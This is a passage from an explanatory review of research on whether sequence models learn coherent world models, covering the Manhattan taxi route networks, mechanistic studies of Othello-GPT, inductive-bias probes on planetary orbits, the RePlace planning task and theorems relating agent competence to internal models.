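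Recovering the whole map is also much harder than learning to make only legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold that no method can learn from examples alone to generate all valid sequences and no others, even when the sequences come from some unknown finite automaton. Learning to generate only valid ones is possible in theory under reasonable assumptions. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) finds that a learner needs relatively little memory to produce only valid sequences if it may miss a great many of the valid ones, but exponentially more to identify the automaton exactly. A model that makes only legal moves may therefore have learned far less than the whole map.

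### What a failed compression test can mean

Two equivalent histories can fail the compression test even when the model correctly identifies their shared state, because a single token below the threshold is enough to fail the pair. Thirty continuations of 50 tokens require 1,500 checks. If each token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, the pair would pass only about 22% of the time.

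Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found something similar in the taxi network trained on random walks. Of 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination, 94 failed the test. The network's activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection in every pair, including those 94.

They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. As the destination went from at most four moves away to more than 60, the typical continuation grew from 17 moves to 85, and the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The activations still identified the shared intersection in 99.8% of cases. The inconsistency in the network's outputs seems to have arisen along the continuation rather than where the two routes met, and a compression score alone cannot show where it arose.

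### Worlds outside the theory

The tests also require researchers to know the true automaton, since they need it to find equivalent histories and check the boundaries. Knowing the automaton is easy for a board game or a fixed street plan, but much harder for most of what people write about. The world must also have finitely many states. Even a simple language of matched brackets breaks this condition if the brackets can nest to any depth, because there is no limit to how many can be open at once. Balogh and Jelasity avoid the restriction by requiring only a rule for which moves are valid after each history.

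Chance also makes it harder to define a state by the moves that can follow. If the same action can lead to several states, a history of actions no longer determines the current state, and a list of permitted sequences leaves out how likely each outcome is. Richens and colleagues' result about goal-directed agents covers such worlds because it concerns the probability of each outcome, but it assumes that the agent sees the whole state and chooses its actions without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions. Vafa and colleagues expect the ideas behind compression and distinction to carry over to richer worlds, but leave that extension to future work.

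## The Manhattan taxi evidence against a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues concluded from their taxi networks that a model can give excellent directions even when its street map is incoherent. Other researchers have since re-examined these networks or trained similar ones, and their results support the conclusion more strongly for some networks than for others.

### How the researchers made the routes

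The researchers started with 15 million New York taxi rides from the first three months of 2014 and removed duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, which left about 3.4 million. They then constructed the routes in three ways.

The shortest-path data contained the shortest route by distance between each taxi ride's pick-up and drop-off points. The noisy data contained the shortest routes under 50 different sets of street lengths, each made by lengthening every street by a random amount to imitate traffic. The random walks did not use the rides. Each began at a random intersection and followed random streets for a preset length, and the point where it stopped became its destination.

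| Routes | Training routes | Training tokens | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

The researchers trained a small and a large network on each set. Both used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but started from random parameters. The table shows whichever size predicted unseen routes better. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

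### Excellent directions and poor compression

The networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of unseen pairs. The shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time. The noisy-path network's routes were the shortest under at least one of the 50 sets of street lengths 94% of the time.

The networks also did well on two standard checks. Their most probable next turn was usually legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection. Their scores on compression and distinction were much more uneven.

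| Network | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures of 100% are rounded, and every network made some mistakes. The random-walk network separated different states almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests.

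The low distinction scores of the other two networks are harder to interpret. A driver with a perfect map who always took the shortest route would also score badly, because the test counts every legal continuation and this driver would reject most of them. But the driver would do well on compression, since the shortest way from a corner to a destination does not depend on how the taxi reached the corner. The compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05 are therefore better evidence that these networks lack a coherent map. In the shortest-path network, compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

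The researchers also tried other rules for deciding which tokens a network permits. One rule accepted only the few most probable tokens, and another accepted the most probable tokens until their total probability passed a set level. Under these rules, the random-walk network's compression score ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. At 0.73, both its distinction scores were 1.00, so the network came much closer to passing under some rules than others, but it never passed.

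### Reconstructing the implied street map

To see what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each network's routes implied. They chose 6,400 random pairs of intersections fewer than 100 moves apart and sampled a route between each pair from each network. A program then fitted the routes to a map one at a time.

The program starts with all the intersections in their true positions and no streets. It follows each route from its origin and does one of three things at every turn:

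1. If the map already has a street leaving in the required direction, the program follows it.
2. If the map has no such street but the real city does, the program adds the real street and follows it.
3. If the real city has no such street either, the program invents one. It tries every intersection within half a mile as the far end, counts how many of the remaining turns it could then follow, and chooses the one that lets the route continue longest.

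If the second N in the invented route "1207, 3391, N, N, W, N, end" leads to a corner with no street going west, the program looks for a nearby intersection from which the final N leads to 3391. If it finds one, it adds a street from the corner to that intersection and labels it "west", even if the intersection lies to the east.

This procedure is lenient toward the network. It places the intersections correctly, uses real streets wherever it can, and, when it has to invent a street, chooses the one that saves as much of the route as possible. When the researchers ran it on valid routes alone, every street it drew was real. But it doesn't allow an intersection to have two exits in the same direction or, in the main version, more than four exits in total. It gives up on any route that it cannot fit within these limits.

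The map for the random-walk network contained many false streets. Some ran in a direction that contradicted their label, and others could exist only as flyovers above the real streets.

A network with an accurate map might still produce such a picture if it made occasional mistakes when writing out directions. To test this, the researchers took valid routes and changed one randomly chosen direction in some of them, so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real city. They concluded that the network's map was itself wrong.

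### How far the picture depends on the method

The finding that the routes do not fit the real city holds when the program's settings change. The researchers also allowed eight exits at each intersection and streets of up to a mile, and every combination produced an incoherent map for all three networks.

The settings do affect how many routes the map can fit. For the random-walk network, the program failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes under the strictest settings and 1,323 under the loosest. Only about 20% of the routes, or 1,280, were invalid, so the strictest settings must have led the program to reject roughly 700 valid routes, presumably because false streets had used up the exits and left none for real ones.

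Only 65% to 80% of the networks' routes between random pairs of intersections were valid, compared with more than 95% for pairs like those in training. The researchers also drew maps from 50,000 routes between pairs like those in training, and these maps contained false streets too.

A false street looks the same on the map whether the network makes that mistake once in thousands of turns or every time. The map therefore shows that some routes do not fit the real street plan, but it is a poor guide to how often routes depart from it.

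The control with random errors rules out isolated slips in an otherwise correct route, but it does not rule out an accurate map combined with a mistaken position. After the altered direction, the rest of a control route is still correct, so one false street to the true next corner repairs all of it. If a network loses track of where it is on an accurate map, its later turns may suit the wrong part of the city, and the program may need several false streets to fit them.

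### Detours and the claim that every network failed

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks could recover from detours. As a network generated a route, they sometimes replaced its next turn with another legal one, either a random turn or the one the network ranked lowest. They always left a way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves. The table shows the percentage of valid routes for each probability of a detour at any turn.

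| Network and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths, lowest-ranked | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths, lowest-ranked | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, lowest-ranked | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

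A 1% chance of a detour sounds small, but it applies at every turn. The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so the share with no detour at all is about

0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68.

The shortest-path network found the shortest route almost every time without detours, but completed 69% of its routes with random detours. This suggests that a single unexpected turn was enough to ruin almost any route.

The random-walk network, by contrast, still completed 97% of its routes when there was a 50% chance of a random detour at every turn. Its task may have been somewhat easier, because the origins and destinations of random walks tend to be close together. Beckmann and colleagues put the typical distance at nine moves. Even so, the network had to track its position through long sequences of turns it had not chosen.

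The popular claim that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail" comes from MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study. Detours did cause the networks trained on shortest and noisy paths to fail, but not the one trained on random walks. The same article quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy to 67%. That figure matches the result for the shortest-path network, but the published experiment forced individual turns rather than closing streets.

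Other accounts exaggerate the result further. Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real world use, scientists warn* presents it as a finding about large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the Manhattan networks were trained only on routes, and the study tested GPT-4 only on seating puzzles. Quanta Magazine overstates the networks' success by describing nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, when as many as a third of the routes between random pairs of points were invalid.

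### An accurate map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the released random-walk network and argue that it does contain an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern specific to that intersection. On new routes, the pattern closest to the current activations belonged to the right intersection 99.7% of the time.

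The researchers then tested whether the network uses these patterns. In each test, a taxi was one move from its destination. They chose a second intersection that was also one move from the destination but required a different turn. They removed the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the one for the second intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that was correct from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

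A street plan includes the connections between intersections, so the researchers looked for those as well. They trained a probe for each compass direction to predict where a move that way would lead, and tested it at intersections left out of its training. The probes predicted the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time, even though many of the moves were ones the taxi did not take.

On this account, the illegal turns come from errors in how the network represents the taxi's position. The network stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the patterns overlap. On some routes, the signal for the true intersection weakens, background activity grows, and the patterns for other intersections start to influence the next turn. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but impossible where the taxi is.

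These errors are concentrated in situations that training almost never covered. After at least 60 moves, a taxi in the training data was rarely still 20 or more moves from its destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of situations on routes like those in the training data and 5.4% on routes between the more distant pairs used to reconstruct the map, but they accounted for 57.4% of the routes that left the street plan.

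If the model fails because it loses track of its position, restoring the position should help. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the pattern for the correct intersection after every move and repeating the main tests. For the detours, they used a 75% chance of the lowest-ranked legal turn.

| Test of the random-walk network | Without help | With position restored |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with no impossible turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
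| Detour routes completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression precision | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This only partly supports the explanation. With the correct position supplied at every step, the network still failed 28% of the detour routes and 31% of the compression pairs. Some of the detour failures are unrelated to the street plan. In a larger run of 10,000 routes without the correct position supplied, the network made an impossible turn on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%. The compression failures are harder to explain away, although the researchers restored the position at only one layer, which may not have corrected every later calculation.

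The experiments describe this network much better than the reconstructed map does. The network's internal street plan is largely accurate, but its outputs are not consistent with any one plan, so it does not recover the city in the behavioural sense that Vafa and colleagues proposed.

The same methods found no comparable map in the other two networks. The probes for the next intersection were right 23.5% of the time in the shortest-path network and 12.2% in the noisy-path network. Moving the taxi's encoded position produced the expected turn in only 27% and 32% of cases, respectively. Earlier probes had decoded the current intersection more than 90% of the time, but they had been trained on examples from the whole city. When Beckmann and colleagues left a quarter of the intersections out of training, accuracy at those intersections fell to 50% for the shortest-path network and 33% for the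 noisy-path one, compared with over 99% for the random-walk network. The original conclusion therefore looks sound for the shortest-path and noisy-path networks.

### Training networks to recover the street plan

The random-walk network may also have been trained too briefly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on six passes through the same random walks, because performance was still improving after the original study's single pass. Their networks had as many layers as the original but were about a quarter as wide.

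They compared ordinary next-token training with methods that train the network to make additional predictions. Their own method, NextLat, trains a network so that its current activations and the next token are enough to predict its next activations. In the taxi task, the activations after each move should therefore contain whatever the network needs to update its position after the next move. Two other methods, MTP and JTP, train the network to predict several future tokens.

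| Training method | Valid routes between unfamiliar pairs | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| MTP | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Even the ordinary network completed 85% of routes with heavy detours, compared with 74% for the original. Next-token prediction itself therefore does not explain all of the original network's weakness, though the networks also differed in size, so the improvement cannot be attributed to longer training alone. The map reconstructed from the NextLat network's routes still had false streets, but they were sparse and mostly short.

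The JTP result complicates the link between compression and detours. Vafa and colleagues had taken the similar pattern of scores in their own networks as a sign that compression and distinction measure something useful. JTP had by far the lowest compression score but did slightly better on detours than ordinary training. Beckmann and colleagues found another mismatch in a similar network. Early in training, it scored 0.40 on compression when only 1.8% of its routes stayed on real streets, because it permitted the same wrong continuations after both of the histories being compared.

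The improvement in compression is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Beckmann and colleagues scored the released networks with the original study's code, the ordinary network scored 0.52 and NextLat 0.56, close to the 0.52 they measured for the original random-walk network. The newer networks were still better at staying on real streets and handling detours. With a 75% chance of being forced to take the lowest-ranked turn, they completed 77.5% and 78.5% of routes, compared with 63.1% for the original.

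Zhong and colleagues also tried their multi-token training on the shortest-path data, on which the original network had done much worse. They added a method meant to produce similar activations for routes with the same possible futures. They report better compression and better recovery from detours, but they tested only a 1% chance of a detour at each turn. At that rate, most shortest-path routes contain no detour, so the test shows little about how the network would handle repeated detours.

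## The case that models learn action-linked rules

Researchers who traced how Othello-GPT computes the board state found many small, local rules. Other experiments suggest that networks organise information around their next action and lose much of the rest. The first finding concerns how a network computes the state and the second how much of the state it keeps, but sceptics cite both as evidence against an internal map.

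### One neuron's rule

Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from the project, follows one of these rules through the network.

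The rule belongs to neuron 421 in the second of the eight layers. It concerns four squares in a straight line from the edge of the board to the centre, labelled A4, B4, C4 and D4 in the note. (The note uses letters for rows and numbers for columns, unlike the notation used so far.) If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning that the discs belong to the player who has just moved. The rule doesn't need to require that D4 is occupied, because D4 holds a disc from the start.

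This is a sensible heuristic, because a move to A4 must trap at least one disc, and a line of discs running inwards from A4 is a likely place for that to happen. But the move may have trapped discs along the edge or on a diagonal instead, and then B4 or C4 may still belong to the other player. The neuron still fires in those cases because its activation does not depend on the discs' colours.

The note also describes the inputs to neuron 421. In the first layer, one neuron responds when A4 has just been played and pushes neuron 421 to fire. Another, neuron 377, holds neuron 421 back. If B4 appeared earlier in the list of moves, three attention heads detect it and silence neuron 377. The note assumes that a similar mechanism checks C4 but does not trace it.

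In 44 of 50 test games, neuron 421 fired after the move to A4. It did not fire in the other six, where B4 or C4 was empty. In 37 of the 44 games, it pushed the network's reading of both squares towards the right owner. In the other seven, it pushed the reading of at least one square towards the wrong owner, but the network had corrected this by the fifth layer. Even where the rule works, it is only part of the calculation. In the position the note examines most closely, it accounts for 20% to 25% of the change in the network's reading of C4.

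The network uses a simpler method for the easier task of determining which squares are occupied. The companion note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reports that attention heads in the first layer pass a record of each move to later moves.

### From the board to the legal moves

The same project examined how the network gets from the board to its predictions. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, one for each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to groups of patterns making the same move legal. In the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, neurons with F1 scores above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns. With a looser standard, coverage rose to 90.6%.

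Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron is essential. Switching one off in the last layer instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. The researchers suspect that this layer evens out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in the random games used for training.

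The rules behind these pattern detectors are local but exact. Together, the 1,036 patterns are Othello's legal-move rule written out square by square. A network that checked every pattern correctly would apply that rule exactly, even if no part of it represented the general idea of trapping a disc. Neuron 421's rule, by contrast, is only usually right.

### A competing account of the calculation

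*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later post based on a bachelor's thesis, proposes that attention heads copy each disc's colour from recent moves. They give more weight to later moves, and especially to a move that flipped the disc. In one example, the network's early layers had the wrong colour after move 18 for a disc that had been flipped at move 16. At the next move, the attention heads used the reading from move 16 and corrected the mistake. An approximation based on this idea matched the colours in the attention layers' output 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% of the time for some combinations of layer, move and square.

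Besides copying colours, the network has to turn over the discs that the latest move traps. The author found neurons that seemed to do this, each for a particular line of discs, and tested whether they were sufficient. For every move, the author kept the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. If the kept neurons were sufficient, the right discs should still have turned over in the network's internal board. In most layers, the result was no better than replacing every neuron. It was better in later layers, but there the test left many neurons untouched.

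The author calls this "mild evidence" against the claim that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and acknowledges testing only one family of rules, possibly with buggy code. The result makes it less likely that the network consists of one rule per neuron, but it doesn't suggest that the network replays the game. Copying a disc's last known colour is also a heuristic, and on both accounts the early layers produce a rough board that later layers correct.

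### Whether a shallow network could do better

Other researchers replied that a large set of local rules may be close to the best that a network like Othello-GPT can do. It has too few layers to replay a long game, and it cannot easily reuse its earlier results, because each layer can use only what the layers before it computed for previous moves. If the network finishes computing the board after move 20 in its sixth layer, no layer before the seventh can use that board to process move 21, and by then the new board should already be finished. The network can therefore take only provisional information from earlier moves, and a rule that is probably right is one way to supply it.

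A network also cannot loop. An ordinary program can contain one rule about trapped discs and apply it to every square in turn. Othello-GPT has to check the whole board in a single pass, so it needs a separate copy of the rule for each place where it might apply. Even a general rule would then look like a long list of rules about particular squares.

Computer arithmetic offers a useful comparison. Someone adding two binary numbers by hand works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column overflows. A fast circuit can work out every carry at once. With the columns numbered from the right, and with aᵢ and bᵢ for the digits in column i, a carry enters column k exactly when some column i to its right satisfies two conditions:

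aᵢ = bᵢ = 1, and aⱼ = 1 or bⱼ = 1 for every column j between i and k.

The circuit checks every possible i at once. Its many small components each test a few digits, and none of them performs addition, but the answer is always right. Someone who examined the components one at a time could easily mistake the circuit for a bag of heuristics.

This comparison weakens the argument that a network relying on local rules has a poor grasp of the game. It fits the network's pattern detectors well, since they check the conditions that make a move legal, but is less apt for neuron 421, which was wrong in seven of 44 games, while every check in the adding circuit is exact. Nobody in the exchange proved how well an eight-layer network could do, so the claim that Othello-GPT is close to optimal is also an informed guess.

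### How unreliable rules can produce an accurate board

Neuron 421 was right about 84% of the time that it fired. Suppose that 11 rules of that quality voted on the owner of a disc and made their mistakes independently. The majority would be wrong only if at least six rules were wrong together, which has a probability of

Σ C(11, w) × 0.16ʷ × 0.84¹¹⁻ʷ ≈ 0.004,

where the sum runs over w from 6 to 11 and C(11, w) is the number of ways to choose w rules out of 11. The majority would therefore be right 99.6% of the time.

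In practice, the rules' errors aren't independent, because every rule that assumes a move to A4 trapped discs on the inward line will fail when the move trapped discs only along the edge. But a network can learn other rules for those cases, as Othello-GPT seems to have done in the seven games where its later layers corrected neuron 421. Training rewards such corrections wherever the errors are common enough to affect the network's predictions.

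A board computed by heuristics can therefore be accurate. The high accuracy of Othello-GPT's internal board on unseen games is better evidence of this than how the network computes the board. The method matters more for predicting where the board will be wrong. Statistical rules are most likely to fail where several give the same wrong answer and training provided few chances to correct it.

### What a network finds easy to learn next

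The claim that networks discard information needs different evidence. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues look for it in how a trained network adapts to a new task. They start from the premise that a small set of examples never determines what to predict for everything else, so a learner has to fill the gap with its own assumptions. Its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others is its inductive bias. If a network has learned to track the Othello board, it should apply what it learns about one list of moves to another that leads to the same board.

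For Othello, their inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. They give every board a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all lists of moves leading to the same board share a label.
2. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists, which means that they continue its training on this small new task.
3. They record the labels that the network predicts for lists it has not seen.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
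5. They compare the predictions for pairs of lists across all the repetitions.

Many of the test boards never appear among the labelled examples, so the network cannot know their labels. But it should still make the same guess for two lists that lead to the same board. Let m(x) be the label that it predicts for list x, and φ(x) the board that x leads to. The two scores are based on

P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

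and

1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The first measures whether the network respects states, and the second measures whether it distinguishes them. They resemble sequence compression and sequence distinction, but they concern what the network learns next rather than which moves it already permits. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A low score does not show whether the network discarded the state or kept it in a form that fine-tuning on 100 examples does not readily use.

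### Predicting planets without Newton's law

The paper's best-known result concerns the solar system. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law of force behind them.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to 10 planets, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move. But when the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it generalised poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions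 for similar ones.

They then tested it on gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between the sun and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the network's predictions of the size of the force. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and obtained five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method that received the true masses and distances led to the correct law all five times.

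Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their experiment does not quite support this. The five galaxies were random samples of 1,000 predictions from a single fine-tuned network. If those predictions are noisy, a program searching for a formula will fit the noise in each sample differently, even if the network treats all the samples alike. The five formulas show that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they don't establish that it uses a different law for each sample.

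The test of the size of the force is also difficult for a reason unrelated to world models. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its own mass, so its mass cancels out:

G m₁m₂ / r² ÷ m₂ = G m₁ / r²,

where m₁ is now the mass of the sun and m₂ that of the planet. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit, so the positions contain almost no information about m₂, which the network needs to calculate the force. The researchers partly compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The comparison method received the mass outright.

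The test on our own solar system avoids this problem. The researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the calculation. The scaled forces depend only on the planet's position relative to the sun, and the network receives both positions as input, so missing information cannot explain its poor predictions. These results suggest that learning to predict orbits did not make force, a simple and closely related quantity, easy to learn.

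Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and asked for the remaining values. The answers were mostly poor, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the quantity as well as calculate it.

### Boards that allow the same moves

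Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello. One was a transformer, the design behind Othello-GPT and most large language models. The other four, two older designs and two newer ones, pass a running summary from one token to the next. According to the paper's table, each network's most probable move was legal at least 99.2% of the time, although the main text gives about 90%.

To find out what these networks use in place of the full board, the researchers sorted pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal next moves. If a network groups boards by their legal moves, it should have more trouble telling two boards apart when those moves are the same.

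| Network | Respects states | Distinguishes states | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

The last two columns give the score for distinguishing states in each group of pairs. Every network was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, as the hypothesis predicts. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board. Boards with mistakes often still allowed the same moves as the true board. A disc in the wrong colour does not affect the next prediction if it is not on a line that affects a legal move.

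This is the best evidence that networks favour the information their next action requires, but they don't lose everything else. A network that kept only the legal moves could not distinguish boards that share them, so it should score about 0 on those boards. The five networks scored between 0.458 and 0.553, so they retained much more than the legal moves.

The gap between the two groups could also arise because states with the same legal moves are similar in other ways. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a simpler world, where an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions. The three middle positions allow the same moves, but they are also closer together, averaging 1.3 steps apart compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A network that sometimes confused neighbouring positions would produce the same gap even if it ignored which moves were legal. Othello boards with the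 same legal moves may also be alike in other ways.

The overall scores also need caution, because they miss a benefit of learning Othello that a more direct test in the same paper found. By those scores, the transformer respected states no better after learning the game than when it started from random parameters (0.703 compared with 0.708), and distinguished them less well (0.624 compared with 0.843). In the more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned networks to say whether a board had more black or white discs, which depends on the colour of every disc. The transformer was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned Othello, and 75.4% if it had not. Learning to predict moves must have given it something useful for working out the whole board.

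Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also did better on such tasks. They report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are negative for all three tasks, between −0.48 and −0.96, so networks with better probe scores tended to do worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this pattern, so the negative correlations aren't strong evidence against the probe. But they don't support the claim that better probe scores predict better performance.

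The probe also covers only a small part of Othello. Its test lists come from 210 openings that use the same 10 moves in different orders, which can lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues chose them so that a network could not succeed just by checking whether two lists contain the same moves. That is a good control, but the scores don't cover the crowded boards later in the game, when many more discs have been flipped.

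### Descriptions of the world and descriptions of the goal

The networks trained on Othello had to predict every legal move. A language model carrying out a task in ordinary words may need even less of the state, because it only has to reach a goal. Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), give the example of a text about objects in boxes. A reader can remember where each object is or just count the objects in each box. The count is enough to answer questions about how many objects a box holds, but not to say what will be in each box after a key is moved to box C.

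RePlace is a planning task designed to find out which kind of description language models keep. The model reads about a row of containers, the objects in them and the arrangement it must produce. It can move left or right, pick up an object or put one down. In one example, the agent stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter, and it must take the letter to produce the desired arrangement. It still has to move a beer and collect a key elsewhere.

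Li, Cao and Cheung use a theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, to distinguish several levels of description. Each level treats some states as the same and discards the differences between them.

| What the description preserves | What it contains in RePlace |
|---|---|
| The effects of every action | The place of every object and of the agent, now and in the desired arrangement |
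| The value of every action | The agent's place, what it holds, what is nearby, which containers it must visit and the next object to handle |
| The best next action | The next object to handle and the direction in which it lies |

A description that preserves values merges two states s₁ and s₂ only if every action a is equally good in both, that is, if

Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a),

where Q* is the greatest total reward the agent can expect after taking the action. Such a description shows that picking up the letter is a good move, but not what the world will look like afterwards. At the lowest level, the example reduces to "the letter, in this container".

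The researchers tested several models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. Given a few worked examples, most almost never completed the task. After fine-tuning on the task, the larger Llama 2 model's success rate rose from 3% to 88%, and Mistral's rose from 2% to 92%. The researchers then probed the models' activations for each item of information. Models that could do the task tended to keep the descriptions tied to the goal rather than the general one needed to predict the effects of actions. Models that performed near chance preserved none of the descriptions well.

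This finding supports the sceptical claim more directly than the Othello results do, because the levels of description really differ in RePlace. But the probes read only the activations at the last token, from which the model chooses its next action. A fact missing from those activations is not lost to the model, because the original text remains available at every step and the model can look up where the key is when needed. The finding also concerns models trained or prompted for one kind of task, which never requires them to answer questions about objects irrelevant to the plan.

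Li, Cao and Cheung argue that Othello cannot separate these levels, because the set of legal moves is enough to recover most of the board. On their view, a successful probe may show only that the network represents which moves are legal. This seems wrong for positions late in the game. With four squares empty, there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of legal moves, but far more possible arrangements of discs on the other 60 squares. Probes of Othello-GPT are less accurate on these positions than on earlier ones, but still much more accurate than the set of legal moves alone would allow.

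### What competence requires an agent to know

Richens and colleagues proved mathematically that any agent which successfully pursues long sequences of goals must know how its actions change the world, and that its choices reveal this knowledge. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to agents that sometimes fail and know only part of the world.

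The theorem's definition of "partial" uses affordances, a term from psychology for actions that a situation makes possible. An intent describes what should happen when an agent takes an action, such as a block ending up in a robot's gripper. The action is an affordance in a given state if its real outcome is close enough to the intent. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is beside it, but not when the robot is across the room. In general, a partial model may predict the results of only some actions or only some features of the world. The theorem establishes a model that is partial because it covers only afforded actions, in the states that afford them.

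The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that picking up a block succeeds with an unknown probability P. The agent must try it n times, and its first action signals whether it is aiming for at most k successes or for more than k. A competent agent chooses the more likely result, so if n is 100 and the agent changes its choice when k reaches 30, P is about 0.3. Repeating this for other actions and outcomes recovers the agent's partial model from its choices alone.

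The theorem needs several assumptions:

- It must be possible to get from any state to any other, and at least one state must afford two actions.
- The agent must always make the same choice in the same circumstances.
- On any given task, the probability that the agent's chance of success is more than ζ below the best possible must be less than δ.
- These failures must be independent from one task to another.

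If P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then for any margin ε greater than 0,

P(|P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρⁿᵋ / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

For example, let n be 100, ζ be 0.1 and δ be 0.01. Then φ is about 0.055, and with a margin of 0.02, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth with a probability of at least 95%. This requires an agent that is competent at very long tasks, because 100 repetitions form a sequence of 201 steps. The guarantee also weakens quickly as failures become more common. If δ rises to 0.1, the guaranteed probability of that accuracy falls to 10%.

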